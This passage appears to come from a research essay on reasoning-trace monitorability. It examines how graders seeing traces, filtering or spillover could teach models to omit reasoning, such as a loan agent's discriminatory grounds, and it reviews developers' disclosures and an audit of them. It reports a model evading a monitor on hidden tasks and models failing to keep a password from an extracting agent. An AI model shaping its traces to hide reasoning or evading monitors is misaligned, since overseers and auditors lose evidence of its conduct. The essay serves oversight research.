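A grader that penalises personal data in a trace puts the same kind of pressure on it as one that penalises talk of cheating, whatever the developer's motive. A developer could also apply this pressure by accident. Suppose a training task asks a model to write an office rota, the files show that an employee called Marta is having chemotherapy, and the grader is instructed to reward discretion about health. If the grader receives only the rota, it penalises the model for revealing her illness there. If a bug also includes the trace, the grader may penalise the sentence "Marta has chemotherapy on Tuesdays, so she should work on Wednesday," even though the rota doesn't reveal her illness. The model can avoid the penalty by writing only "Marta should work on Wednesday" in its trace.

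There is no evidence that this happened. Anthropic identifies the kinds of task affected but not what the reward code scored in each. Redwood Research doesn't specify what OpenAI's graders rewarded. Neither account mentions or rules out a grader for privacy or personal data. Of the areas Anthropic lists, office tasks seem most likely to involve personal data, because office files contain many names and messages.

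The closest thing to a disclosed rule about sensitive content is in a footnote to Anthropic's risk update. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". Anthropic doesn't define harmful content there, so we can't tell whether it included private information. If a developer trained one model to leave illnesses out of its traces and later dropped the rule, the next model could still learn the omission through this kind of imitation.

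Filtering can have a similar effect. Anthropic acknowledges that filters with access to reasoning traces selected some of the transcripts used for supervised fine-tuning. A developer might sensibly use such a filter to remove personal data from training examples, but discarding every trace that mentioned someone's health would also discard examples of honest reasoning about health. Replacing the personal details with placeholders would preserve those examples.

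Training on answers alone can also change traces. Mythos Preview sometimes writes trace-like text in its replies, which graders are supposed to see. Anthropic suggests that training on those replies could make the model less likely to state secrets in its trace too. Redwood Research suspects that such spillover has affected Claude's traces more than the accidents have. If so, teaching a model to keep diagnoses out of its answers might also remove some diagnoses from its traces, perhaps along with the reasoning based on them, and a ban on grading traces wouldn't prevent that.

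The accidents are weak evidence about what deliberate privacy training would do. OpenAI's graders received traces in a small share of episodes, and the traces seem to have had little effect on the scores. A developer who wanted private traces would make the scores depend on personal data in the traces, and would apply the grader wherever such data appeared. That training pressure would be much stronger, so the lack of a clear effect in GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't show whether it would be safe.

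Redwood's point about rare statements applies more directly. A loan agent might cite an applicant's illness in one trace out of thousands. If training removed only those statements, the average score across many monitoring tests could stay the same while an auditor lost the evidence of discrimination. To detect that loss, a developer would have to test for that kind of statement before and after training.

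### Current policies on shaping traces

Anthropic states that it generally doesn't train models by directly rewarding them for making their reasoning look a particular way, and that it doesn't train directly against the monitors it uses during training and deployment. It states no exception for privacy, so a grader that penalised traces for mentioning diagnoses would seem to conflict with this approach. Redacting a trace after it is finished would not conflict with it, because the edit has no effect on the model's score.

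In August, Anthropic introduced controls meant to keep accidental exposure below 0.1% of episodes, according to Webull. That would be a large improvement on 8%, but the 0.1% limit is still at least ten times the share in the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which Redwood thought might have affected behaviour because it came so late in training. A target based only on the number of exposed episodes doesn't account for when in training they occur, or for whether the grader checks a spreadsheet total or responds to every word of the trace.

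Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives no new exposure figure in its update on alignment risk. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the models most capable of controlling the contents of their traces that the company has tested, and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In LinuxArena, a test of hidden tasks, Mythos 5.1 escaped detection 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The lower rate is consistent with the trace still helping the monitor, although turning on reasoning may also change how the model behaves.

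OpenAI's main disclosed safeguard is the detector that found the company's own accident. Redwood Research thinks the detector could reliably solve this particular problem, but warns that companies also need procedures to catch mistakes they haven't yet thought of. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though Argon's traces remain legible and informative. The paper also cites a DeepMind Institute essay that calls for more scrutiny of whether training practices encourage opaque reasoning, but the essay doesn't establish what Google's graders can see.

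### The audit of company disclosures

Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They chose five indicators that they think every leading developer should report, and all three companies received the same ratings:

| Indicator | What a developer should report | Rating for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Access to raw traces for qualified outsiders, and relevant details of the model's design | Partial |
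| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the trace | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the trace than with actions alone | Full |

A partial rating typically means that a company covered only one domain or method, published the result outside its system card, or gave a summary instead of raw data. Even companies with full ratings for uplift can't be compared directly, because they use different tasks and measures. Companies with the same rating also differ in what they disclose. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI publish faithfulness tests, while Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its safety reports.

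The audit doesn't measure whether graders saw traces. Davies and Bearman considered "optimization pressure" on traces as an indicator and scored it from 1 to 5 on five scales. It received 5 for how informative it would be but 1 for how easily an outsider could verify it, and its total of 12 out of 25 was too low for selection. They describe this pressure as the best-documented cause of obscured reasoning, but consider information about it highly sensitive commercially. They acknowledge that the scores are the judgement of a few people, but optimization pressure is hard for outsiders to check. A developer could score well on the audit without revealing how it had trained its traces, which limits the audit's use for comparing companies.

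None of the 21 indicators they considered concerns private data. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces, and they accept that companies have reasons for caution, such as the risk that competitors will copy their models or that traces will contain dangerous information. They don't discuss users' privacy, but it need not prevent this access, because outsiders could send their own prompts to a model instead of reading customers' traces.

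Anthropic's documents include a test that resembles a privacy test. The company gives a model a password and tells the model never to reveal it, and then another AI agent tries to extract the password over a long conversation. None of Anthropic's recent models could reliably keep the password secret. As with control over traces, success would reassure a hospital but worry a safety team. The test measures resistance to questioning, so it can't show how often a model copies a patient's diagnosis into an ordinary trace.

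No developer's disclosure in the audit gives the rate at which private data appears in traces. Measuring it might not require much new access. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ten working days of access with visible reasoning. METR used the access to test the model's research skills. If the visible reasoning was the raw trace, an evaluator with the same access could run the restaurant-booking prompts and publish the leak rate.
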